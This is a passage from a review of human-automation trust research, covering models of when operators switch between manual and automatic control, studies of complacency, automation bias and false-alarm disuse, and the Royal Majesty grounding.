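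Another possible explanation is that the two situations gave operators different information. Operators using the automation can see it fail, while those struggling by hand see only their own results and might not know whether the automation would do better. Neither explanation means that people always prefer manual control. In the juice plant that Gao and Lee modelled, operators tended to favour automatic control, although each trial there also started in automatic mode.

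### A replication with different results

At the University of Tsukuba, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the milk plant and repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with 12 male students for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Lee excluded three students from the analysis because they had let the plant crash. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) published the replication as an article, *Revisiting human-machine trust*.

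Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout use of the automatic pump. On its own, it accounted for 86% to 92% of the variance in trust ratings at the four times examined, compared with 26% to 69% for faith. Dependability was also the main predictor in two other experiments in the thesis, one in a driving simulator and one with engineering students in the milk plant.

This is good reason to doubt that faith generally comes first. It is weaker evidence that people base their trust on an understanding of how the machine works, which is what Lee and See mean by process. Participants rated dependability by how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", which is close to rating their trust in it, so a strong correlation between the two ratings is not very informative. The predictability and dependability ratings were also so closely related at two of the four times that they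 were hard to separate in the analysis, and the data came from only nine people.

The replication also leaves open whether distrust spreads. Neither kind of fault significantly affected the separate ratings of the pump's control and its display. Some participants could not identify the errors, which in the constant case were 10% of the pump rate, and a fault that an operator does not notice cannot cause much distrust.

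### How often operators switch

Muir and Moray's account suggests that operators change modes as their trust changes. But in the replication, three participants used only manual control and three used only the automatic pump. Jieun Lee reports an average of 26.8 switches between modes, compared with 30.13 in the original experiment. However, 26.8 is also the average number of manual pump adjustments across the nine experimental conditions, so it is almost certainly a count of adjustments rather than switches.

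If most people never switch, a correlation between trust and use mainly reflects differences between people. Those who trust the automation more also use it more, but a change in one person's trust would not necessarily change what that person does. In the replication, the correlation was 0.31, so trust accounted for about 10% of the variance in use. Participants spent 63.9% of the time in automatic mode, compared with 11.67% in the original study. Lee suggests that this is because people are now more used to automation, or because the students found manual control hard and lost confidence in it.

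In the juice plant, more operators switched to manual control as a fault in the automation grew from trial to trial. Within a four-minute trial, they almost always spent either all or none of their time in automatic control. A good model therefore has to explain why people stay in one mode for a long time and then change completely.

### Gao and Lee's model

Gao and Lee adapted a theory from psychology in which a person gathers evidence for each option until their preference crosses a threshold. Their model follows the same chain from beliefs to behaviour as Lee and See's account of trust. The operator's belief B about how capable the automation is moves towards its true capability C at each step:

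B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b1) × [C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)]

Here b1 stands for how poorly the display conveys capability. If b1 is 1, the operator learns the true value at the next step. If it is 10, each step closes only a tenth of the gap. Trust T then follows belief:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + noise

The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight new information gets. A small s means a lot of inertia. The noise represents everything else that affects trust, such as shifts in attention. Self-confidence SC follows an equation of the same form, based on the operator's belief about their own manual capability. The operator's preference for automatic control is the difference between the two:

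P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

An operator in automatic mode switches to manual when P falls below −θ, and one in manual mode switches back when P rises above θ. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode. Gao and Lee expect θ to be higher for important or risky decisions, because people deliberate longer over them. The stakes affect the model only through θ, whereas the expected-loss rule weighs the loss from each error separately.

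### A worked run

In this example, s is 0.5 and θ is 0.27, values that Gao and Lee used for the juice plant. The example leaves out the noise and sets belief equal to capability at every step. Self-confidence stays at 0.6. The automation's capability and the operator's trust both start at 0.9, so the preference is 0.3 and the operator is using automatic control. A fault then cuts capability to 0.2 for three steps, after which it returns to 0.9.

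| Step | Automation's capability | Trust | Preference | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.300 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.550 | −0.050 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.375 | −0.225 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.288 | −0.313 | Manual |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.594 | −0.006 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.747 | 0.147 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.823 | 0.223 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.862 | 0.262 | Manual |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.881 | 0.281 | Automatic |

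The operator switches to manual at step 3, although the automation has been worse than manual control since step 1. After the repair, the operator takes five steps to switch back to automation. Trust rises quickly at first but slows as it approaches 0.9, and the operator switches back only when it exceeds 0.87.

Trust also falls by 0.35 in the first step, half of the distance to its new level. This helps to reconcile the inertia of trust with experiments by Lewandowsky and colleagues, which Kelly and colleagues say showed an abrupt drop in trust after a fault. With s at 0.5, the two latest beliefs make up three-quarters of the current level of trust, so a single bad experience can have a large immediate effect but take several steps to have its full effect.

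The threshold can keep an operator in the worse mode indefinitely. If the repair restored the automation to only 0.85, the preference would never rise above 0.25, and the operator would stay in manual control at 0.6. The same would happen if practice during the fault raised self-confidence to 0.65. This is realistic because the juice plant operators became much more self-confident when they used manual control during automation faults. In the full model, noise would sometimes push such an operator over the threshold.

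A poor display delays the operator's response to a fault, and the operator may miss a short fault altogether. Gao and Lee set b1 to 2 for a version of the juice plant with sounds that reflected the state of the system, and to 10 for a version with meaningless noise. Even with b1 at 2, the three-step fault would end before trust had fallen far enough for the operator to switch to manual control. If the fault continued, the operator would switch at step 5 with b1 at 2, but not until step 18 with b1 at 10.

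### When automation shows its performance only in use

While controlling the plant by hand in the worked run, the operator could see that the automation had recovered. Some automation allows this. For example, an air traffic controller can watch how a radar performs without acting on its information. But nobody can tell how well a photocopier's automatic sorter works without using it.

For automation of the second kind, the model needs a different rule for belief during manual control, when there is no new evidence. Gao and Lee assume that belief drifts back towards the operator's initial belief:

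B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b0) × [initial belief − B(n − 1)]

With b0 at 1, belief returns to its initial level at once. With a large b0, the operator's latest impression lasts much longer.

In the same run, with an initial belief of 0.9, the operator believes the automation's capability is 0.2 after switching to manual at step 3. If b0 is 50, a value Gao and Lee tried, belief recovers so slowly that the operator needs 157 steps to return to automatic control. If b0 is 1, the operator returns after five steps. The operator would also return after five steps if nobody had repaired the fault, but would then switch back to manual three steps later.

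The automation's actual state does not affect when the operator returns to using it, so first impressions matter a great deal. With an initial belief of 0.5, trust would settle at 0.5 and the operator would never return, however good the automation had become. An operator who heard bad things about a system before using it could therefore abandon it for good after one fault, while a colleague who started out optimistic would try it again.

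Gao and Lee simulated automation whose performance operators could see from manual mode and automation whose performance they could not. The simulated operators behaved the same way in both cases until the automation recovered, then returned to it sooner if they could see its performance. This difference might explain why trust in an automatic pump did not fully recover in one experiment, while participants in other studies resumed using automation without delay. It might also help explain why Lee and Moray's operators persisted with failing manual control. Designers could reduce the problem by running the automation's calculations in the background and showing operators what it would have done.

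Similarly, an operator who leaves the automation on gets no new evidence about their manual control, so their self-confidence may reflect how good they were when they last practised.

### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee tested their model against data from 24 people who had operated the juice plant. They simulated 100 operators over 28 trials and compared the share of each trial that simulated and real operators spent in automatic control. The model accounted for 74%, 77%, 77% and 79% of the variance in the four experimental conditions, which combined the two sound versions with the order of the automatic and manual faults.

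The fit is good, but Gao and Lee chose the parameters partly by searching for values that fitted the same data. They also assumed that the faults alone determined how capable the automation and the operator were. They acknowledge that a good fit is not sufficient evidence for the model, and that the model needs testing on other tasks.

They also changed one parameter at a time in the condition where the model's fit was 79%. Without a threshold, the simulated operators switched constantly and the fit dropped to 6%. With a threshold of 0.7, they never changed their initial decision and the fit was 4%. Removing the inertia of trust, by setting s to 1, reduced the fit only to 77%, and assuming a perfect display raised it slightly, to 80%. People's choices therefore strongly support something like a threshold, but only weakly support inertia in trust itself.

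The better evidence for inertia comes from operators' own ratings. John Lee's experiments showed it directly. In the juice plant, the model's trust values followed the average ratings fairly closely, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. Its self-confidence values matched the ratings almost as well except in one condition, where the correlation was 0.47, largely because one participant's self-confidence fell sharply when a fault began.

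Newer experiments support the idea that operators weigh trust against self-confidence in tasks other than pasteurisation, but they also show that this comparison does not fully explain operators' choices. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran one experiment in a simulated warehouse and two in which participants had to detect hostile ships. People used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the warehouse task harder did not change how much they used it. Gao and Lee's model would predict this, because the added difficulty did not change their self-confidence either.

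In the ship task, automation use differed between the easiest and hardest of four levels. In the third experiment, use depended on how heavy people felt their workload was, as well as on changes in trust relative to self-confidence. Overloaded operators may hand a task to the automation because they have no capacity left for it, whatever they think of the automation. Patton reviewed earlier studies and found that trust and dependence on automation were not strongly correlated, so researchers should not use one as a measure of the other.

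## Following when one should override: over-trust

Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the automation can do, and it can lead to misuse. In Gao and Lee's model, operators leave automation on until their trust in it has fallen well below their self-confidence, so an operator who trusts it too much may keep following it long after it has failed.

Operators can follow an automated system's wrong decision because of complacency or automation bias. Complacent operators monitor the automation too little to notice its failures. Operators with automation bias rely on its output instead of searching for and weighing information themselves, and may follow its recommendation even when contrary evidence is on the screen. The two are hard for an observer to tell apart because the operator lets the wrong decision stand in both cases.

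### Steady reliability and poor monitoring

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

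For some participants, the routine consistently detected either about 88% of malfunctions or just over half of them. For others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied. Average reliability is unlikely to explain the difference, because one constant level was above the alternating automation's average and the other was below it.

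When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency therefore differs from the fading attention in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, where people had nothing to do but watch. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants neglected the automation when other work competed for their attention.

A plausible explanation for the effect of steady reliability is that people decide how often to look based on what they expect to find. Suppose a malfunction occurs every two minutes and the automation catches 88% of them. The operator then has a missed malfunction to find only about once every 17 minutes. Most glances make tracking less accurate and reveal nothing new, which reinforces the operator's belief that looking is wasted effort. If the reliability keeps changing, what the operator saw ten minutes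 ago is a poor guide to the present, so looking again is more useful. This explanation fits good automation better than poor automation, which would leave the operator something to find every four or five minutes.

A missed failure doesn't prove that an operator was complacent. Someone who divides their attention sensibly between three tasks will miss a few things, and how much monitoring is enough depends on how serious a miss would be. But participants whose automation varied in reliability caught more failures under the same workload, so better monitoring was possible, unless they achieved it by neglecting the tracking or fuel tasks.

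### What an imperfect aid adds and takes away

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each completed eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, and said the gauges and map were always right.

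Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction in another six. An omission error is missing an event because the automation did not announce it, and a commission error is following a wrong instruction.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
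| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 (35%) | about 6 (100%) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Subtracting the other results from the total gives the figure for wrong instructions without the aid. Students with the aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions.

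The abstract of the published article emphasises that people without automation outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about the design of modern cockpits. But people without the aid did better only on the twelve events it got wrong. Across all 100 events, the aid's users gave five more correct responses, with about 11 more on the events it got right and about six fewer on those it got wrong. The aid therefore did more harm than good only if an error on one of those twelve events was at least 1.8 times as serious as an error on one of the others. That could easily be the case in a cockpit, but we can't tell from students missing gauges.

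On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underrated its instructions by about as much. If trust is measured by these estimates, they under-trusted the aid and misused it anyway. Telling them its true reliability would probably have made them follow it more. The students who made more errors tended to believe that the aid made them more accurate and relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map.

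Skitka's report is less clear about whether students who rated the aid as more reliable also made more errors. In its table of correlations, students made fewer errors when they thought the aid failed more often, as one would expect. The text states the opposite, so either the labels or the interpretation must be wrong.

### Looking without taking in

Researchers had treated automation bias as a special case of the general biases and shortcuts in human judgement. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that it also depends on attention, much as complacency does. They regard automation bias and complacency as overlapping results of the same causes. A complacent operator gives too little attention to the raw information that would reveal a failure. An operator who follows a wrong recommendation may have done the same, even while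 looking straight at that information.

In Manzey's later experiments with the simulated space capsule, most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, which fits this account. Anyone looking only at a log of the screens they opened would have concluded that they had checked carefully.

Some participants seem to have noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, so inattention does not explain every case. Their behavior is closer to automation bias as researchers first described it. Making the contrary reading larger or brighter might help someone who overlooked it, but would do little for someone who saw it and assumed the computer was right.

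### Airline pilots and a poor flight plan

Deference can also survive a good deal of active thought. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to change an aircraft's route in response to bad weather. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. They worked with one of three versions of a planning system, with ten pilots on each:

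- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes and the computer worked out fuel and arrival times.
- In the constraints version, pilots could also ask for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain.
- In the automatic version, the computer proposed a route as soon as it found a problem with the original one.

The third of four cases was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, and with its strictest limits it recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. A western route was better, because summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable and these two could have merged. One pilot with the sketching version still chose the eastern route, as did three with the constraints version and four with the automatic version.

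These pilots explored alternatives before settling on a route. Nine of the ten with the automatic version worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of those who sketched. Several pilots with the automatic version drew up a western route, rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight, and fell back on the computer's eastern route without testing it in the same way. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

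With so few pilots, a gap as large as one in ten versus four in ten would turn up about 30% of the time even if the version made no difference. The evidence from the first case is statistically stronger, although every route chosen there was reasonable. In each of the two groups that could get a route from the computer, nine of the ten pilots took the one it suggested. Only two of the pilots who sketched routes chose that one, and most of those who sketched kept further away from the storm.

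Layton and colleagues trace this to what each version led the pilots to look at. Pilots who drew a route one leg at a time had to choose where to go next from a particular waypoint, so they zoomed in on a display that showed how close one option came to the storm and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a complete route viewed it on a map of the whole country, where it looked fine. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow a label, because it does not help a designer decide what to change.

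Some pilots who sketched their own routes without suggestions also chose poorly, so the results don't support withholding suggestions. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers chose a southern route that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind map. In the Texas case, one sketcher went all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route. Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer offer the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They warn that pilots might then fail to notice a better route that the computer had missed.

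### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

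About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, its GPS antenna cable came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed without accounting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to recognise the change, so it kept steering by the estimated position. The map on the console kept showing the ship on its planned track while wind and sea pushed it steadily to the west-southwest. The crew did not notice for about 34 hours, longer than the 24 hours given in Lee and See's summary.

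The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver that fed the map, so the plots always agreed with it. They knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters on the display they were copying from. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so the alarm could not detect the error.

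Other instruments could have revealed the error. The ship had a working Loran-C receiver, which finds a ship's position from radio stations on land. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 5 and 6 o'clock on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two, because a regular comparison should have exposed the growing gap. The depth alarm, normally set to 3 metres, was set to zero, as it would be in port. At its usual setting, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

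That evening the chief officer saw an object on the radar at about the time and place he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and the map gave him no reason to worry. Accepting it as the expected buoy was poor practice, but it was also bad luck, because the evidence he had agreed with the display.

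The second officer, who took over at 8 o'clock, had much better evidence that something was wrong. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track and he thought the radar might have missed it. Lookouts reported high red lights that ships in the traffic lanes do not normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. Switching his radar from a 6-mile to a 12-mile range would have shown him Nantucket. A check that takes seconds is worth making even if the automation is very probably right, when an error could ground a passenger ship.

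The crew's monitoring was poor throughout, but in the last two hours the second officer followed the map rather than the lookouts' reports. The NTSB suggests that three and a half years of reliable service may have convinced the officers that they no longer needed two independent sources of position. They had also learned from experience that GPS trouble came with an alarm and an erratic map, and this time there was neither. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the officers' overreliance on the automation, the second officer's inaction, inadequate training by the cruise line and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system.

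### Following without over-trust

Some operators blindly follow an automated decision without over-trusting it. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about why such errors happen and so lead to ineffective remedies. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

Daeunert's operator, for example, might have no time to check a recommendation or no workable alternative to it. Warnings about over-trust would not help then, but a slower process, a safe way to pause it, or regular manual practice could give the operator a real choice.

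Skipping a check can also be reasonable. About 6% of the instructions from Skitka's aid were wrong, so if each error does 100 units of harm, a perfect check of one instruction prevents about 6 units on average. If looking away from another task would do more harm than that, the operator does better to follow the instruction without checking it, and will sometimes be wrong as a result.

People had enough time to avoid most of the errors in these cases. In Skitka's experiment, a gauge stayed in the red zone for up to ten seconds, and students without the aid responded to 97% of the events that its users often missed. The aid did not noticeably improve its users' tracking either, so there is no sign that they made good use of the attention they saved. The Royal Majesty's officers had clear weather, a calm sea and more than a day to catch their error.

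### Experience, warnings and accountability

Expertise gives limited protection against over-trust. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Layton and colleagues found no relationship between pilots' performance and how much or what kind of flying they had done. Research by Mosier found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. In medicine, Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that wrong computer recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow the recommendations, so expertise may help in some tasks.

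General warnings are weak too. Skitka's and Manzey's students knew that their aids could be wrong. In a second experiment, Skitka's group tested stronger measures on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group was also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

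Only teaching crews about specific errors made a difference. Those crews followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.3 for crews ordered to verify and 3.8 for crews with ordinary training. The teaching did not reduce the number of events they missed, which makes sense because a wrong instruction gives the operator something to check. These results qualify Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training can reduce one kind of error, but crews taught about specific errors still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

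Pairs made about as many errors of each kind as people working alone, although both members were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so a partner with no other duties might catch more errors.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots of highly automated aircraft accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. This second finding emerged only in a later analysis of the same data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place, so it is not good evidence that an organisation could produce the same effect by encouraging the feeling.

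The pilots also tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. Investigators therefore cannot treat an operator's sincere account of a check as proof that it took place. The Royal Majesty's chief officer may have similarly misremembered when he recalled that the Loran-C and the GPS agreed to within a mile, though nobody can establish that now.

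## Overriding when one should follow: under-trust

Under-trust means trusting automation less than its capabilities warrant, and it can lead to disuse. Parasuraman and Riley described disasters that happened after people ignored automated warnings. Most disuse probably does less harm and leaves no record, because an operator who ignores good advice often gets by without it. Much of the evidence therefore comes from laboratory experiments.

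### Opposite errors with the same kind of aid

Some of the best-known experiments come from Mary Dzindolet's group at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, for about three-quarters of a second each. About half showed a camouflaged soldier, who was sometimes easy to see and sometimes not. A computer routine called the contrast detector also judged whether a soldier was present.

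In one experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues showed students the detector's answer before they gave their own. The students knew that it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group, and had no time limit. They answered wrongly 27% of the time when the detector was wrong, but only 13% of the time when it was right. If they had ignored the detector, the two rates should have been about equal, unless it happened to fail on the harder photographs. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people were more likely to misuse the aid than to disuse it, however reliable it was.

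That conclusion is about how often people erred when they had the opportunity, and a good aid gives them far more opportunities for disuse. If the same rates applied to the group with the 90% detector, students would make about five errors on its 20 wrong answers and about 23 on its 180 right answers. That is about 29 errors in total, compared with 20 if they had copied the detector every time. With the 60% detector, they would make about 22 errors by following it and about 16 by rejecting it. These figures are rough, because Dzindolet and colleagues derived the rates using signal detection theory instead of counting errors. Still, people who err at a higher rate when the aid is wrong can make more errors in total by rejecting it when it is right.

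In other experiments, students recorded their own answer and their confidence in it before they saw the detector's. At the end, some learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The experimenters then offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials, and students chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Of those who knew that the detector had done far better, 81% still chose their own. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

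Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias. When the detector's answer comes first, people can use it as a shortcut, but when it comes afterwards, they have already made a decision of their own. But the tasks also differed. In one experiment, students judged each photograph, while in the others they chose once whether their own answers or the detector's would earn the reward. Someone could find the detector useful on every photograph and still prefer to be rewarded for their own answers. To isolate the effect of order, an experiment would have to vary only the order.

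Students also lost little money by choosing their own answers over the detector's. A student who was right 80% of the time, with a detector that was right 90% of the time, would lose an average of one correct answer in ten, or 50 cents. Operators might choose differently if a mistake could wreck a plant.

### Why people chose themselves

The students had to explain their choice in writing, and in one experiment 23% said they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. This is the comparison between trust and self-confidence in Gao and Lee's model. Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to get this comparison wrong because people tend to overestimate their own ability. In a later experiment, telling students how much better the detector was doing, either after each photograph or at the end, reduced disuse, which partly supports this explanation. But overestimation cannot explain all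 of the disuse, because the 81% already had that information.

Among students who learned that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors, 71% said that relying on the aid would not earn them more. They were right, but relying on themselves would not earn them more either. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on themselves gave the students an illusion of control. Preferring one's own answers is not disuse when either choice would earn about the same, but it could become disuse if the preference persists once the aid is better.

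Others felt obliged to rely on themselves. One student wrote that being rewarded for their own performance seemed "more 'fair' to me". Nine of the students with an automated aid (17%) gave reasons like this, compared with 24 of those whose aid was another person (44%). A sense of obligation may therefore matter less with machines than with colleagues, perhaps because people feel they are taking credit for a colleague's work.

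Pride can have a similar effect. *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task* distinguishes errors of appraisal, in which people misjudge whether they or the automation would do better, from errors of intent, in which they know the automation would do better and still don't use it. People who chose between themselves and the automation disused it more, and misused it less, than those who chose between the automation and another person. The paper calls this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. Better information about reliability can correct errors of appraisal but would do little about errors of intent.

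People also expect machines to make few errors. Before they started, Dzindolet's students predicted that the detector would make about 14 errors in 200 trials and a human helper about 46, even though they knew that neither was perfect. In three experiments with nearly 275 students, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, found that people rated automated aids more favourably than human ones but were more likely to disuse them. The researchers explain this by a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines hardly ever fail. An obvious mistake, such as missing a soldier in plain view, then stands out and may make people think the machine is broken, though they forgive the same mistake more readily in a colleague.

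An operator who treats their own answers as correct will also count some of the automation's successes as failures. Suppose the operator is right in 80% of cases and the automation in 90%, with independent errors. They disagree in 26% of cases, and the automation is right in most of these (18% of all cases). Without feedback, a confident operator would count every disagreement as an automation error and conclude that the automation was right only 74% of the time. This could help explain why Skitka's students underrated their aid. *Type of automation failure* (2004), a Georgia Tech thesis, also found that people often perceive automation as less reliable than it is.

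### When most alarms are false

Operators often stop responding to an alarm that has gone off falsely too many times, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Parasuraman and Riley trace many false alarms to designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering the base rate (how often the problem occurs).

Prescribing software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and that the software warns about 90% of these and 4% of the safe ones. It classifies about 96% of prescriptions correctly, but it issues 45 genuine warnings and 398 false ones, so only about one warning in ten is genuine. If doctors had no way to check, obeying every warning would do less harm than ignoring them all only if a dangerous prescription did more than about nine times as much harm as a needless change.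 A serious drug reaction could easily be that harmful, so doctors have good reason to look at each warning before dismissing it.

A high override rate is not enough to show disuse. A doctor who told genuine warnings from false ones without error would override 398 of the 443, or 90%, and cause no harm, while a doctor who overrode 90% at random would let through about 40 of the 45 dangerous prescriptions.

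Even the share of overrides that reviewers judge correct can be misleading. That share would be 100% for the first doctor but still about 90% for the second, because most warnings are false. To learn whether its doctors are ignoring good advice, a hospital has to check how they responded to the genuine warnings.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested the effect of base rates in four experiments with 256 participants. In a simulated chemical plant, participants did mental arithmetic while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system always flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the sound ones, and only the number of faulty containers changed. When about 5% of containers were faulty, 10% of the alarms were genuine. When about 82% were faulty, 90% of the alarms were genuine.

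In the first experiment, participants could not check an alarm, and both kinds of error lost them the same number of points. Their best strategy was to ignore every alarm if fewer than half were genuine, and respond to every one if more than half were. When 10% of alarms were genuine, participants responded to only about 16% of all alarms in the second half of the experiment. When 70% or more were genuine, they responded to almost all of them.

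The 35 participants whose alarms were genuine half the time or less varied more in their responses. Sixteen ignored at least 90% of the alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all of them. When 30% of alarms were genuine, participants with a mixed strategy responded to 47% of all alarms on average. Since they could not tell which alarms were genuine, they would be right only about 51% of the time, compared with 70% if they had ignored every alarm. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these participants were reluctant to do nothing when an alarm sounded. Ignoring nearly all the alarms was therefore often the better choice in this experiment.

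The cry-wolf effect was much smaller in the second experiment, where participants could check each alarm against other data, which took some time. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants checked them more often than they ignored or obeyed them. Doubling the effort needed for a check made little difference.

When participants were given a third task, they checked alarms less often. They obeyed most alarms if 70% were genuine and ignored most if only 10% were. Three of the 12 people in the 10% group ignored more than 90% of alarms. Operators who seem to have stopped trusting an alarm may instead be too busy to check it, and reducing their other work could help more than persuading them to trust the system.

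Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm when they cannot check whether it is real and a missed problem would be far worse than a false alarm. Airlines usually have this rule for the system that warns pilots of an impending collision. Another option is an alarm with several levels that show how likely a real problem is, so that operators can treat warnings differently.

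### Acting on alarms and relaxing in silence

An alarm system also gives information when it is silent. Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, uses "compliance" to mean acting on an alarm and "reliance" to mean taking no action while the system is silent. Research on automation usually uses "reliance" more broadly. In his theory, compliance should depend on how often alarms are genuine, and reliance on how often nothing is wrong when the system is silent. In the prescribing example, only 10% of warnings are genuine, but fewer than one in 1,000 prescriptions without a warning is dangerous, so a doctor can reasonably doubt the warnings and still not worry when there are none.

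If people behaved as the theory recommends, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 of these failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. A fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the failures. The students knew which kind of alarm they had.

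| Alarm | Average time to respond to a genuine alarm | Agreed with genuine alarms | Agreed with correct silence | Followed the alarm's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 96% | 93% | none to follow |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 s | 93% | 92% | 35% |
| Many misses | 0.37 s | 100% | 82% | 5% |

Misses affected only reliance, as Meyer's theory predicts. Students whose alarm missed many failures responded to its alarms as fast as those with a perfect one, but followed the target less accurately because they were watching the gauge. False alarms reduced compliance. Students who experienced them took about four times as long to respond to genuine alarms, probably because they checked the gauge first. They were slower than the group without an alarm, which took 0.91 seconds in the corresponding trials.

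But false alarms also reduced reliance. The alarm in that group never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever it was silent. They followed the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, even in trials where no alarm sounded, so they were apparently still watching the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and damage trust in the whole system. They also consider that students may have been looking ahead to prepare for the next alarm, in which case they might have watched the gauge without distrusting the silence.

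Even students with a perfect alarm disagreed with it in 4% of the trials where it sounded and 7% of those where it was silent. Some of these disagreements may have been slips, because a student who pressed the button too early could not take it back.

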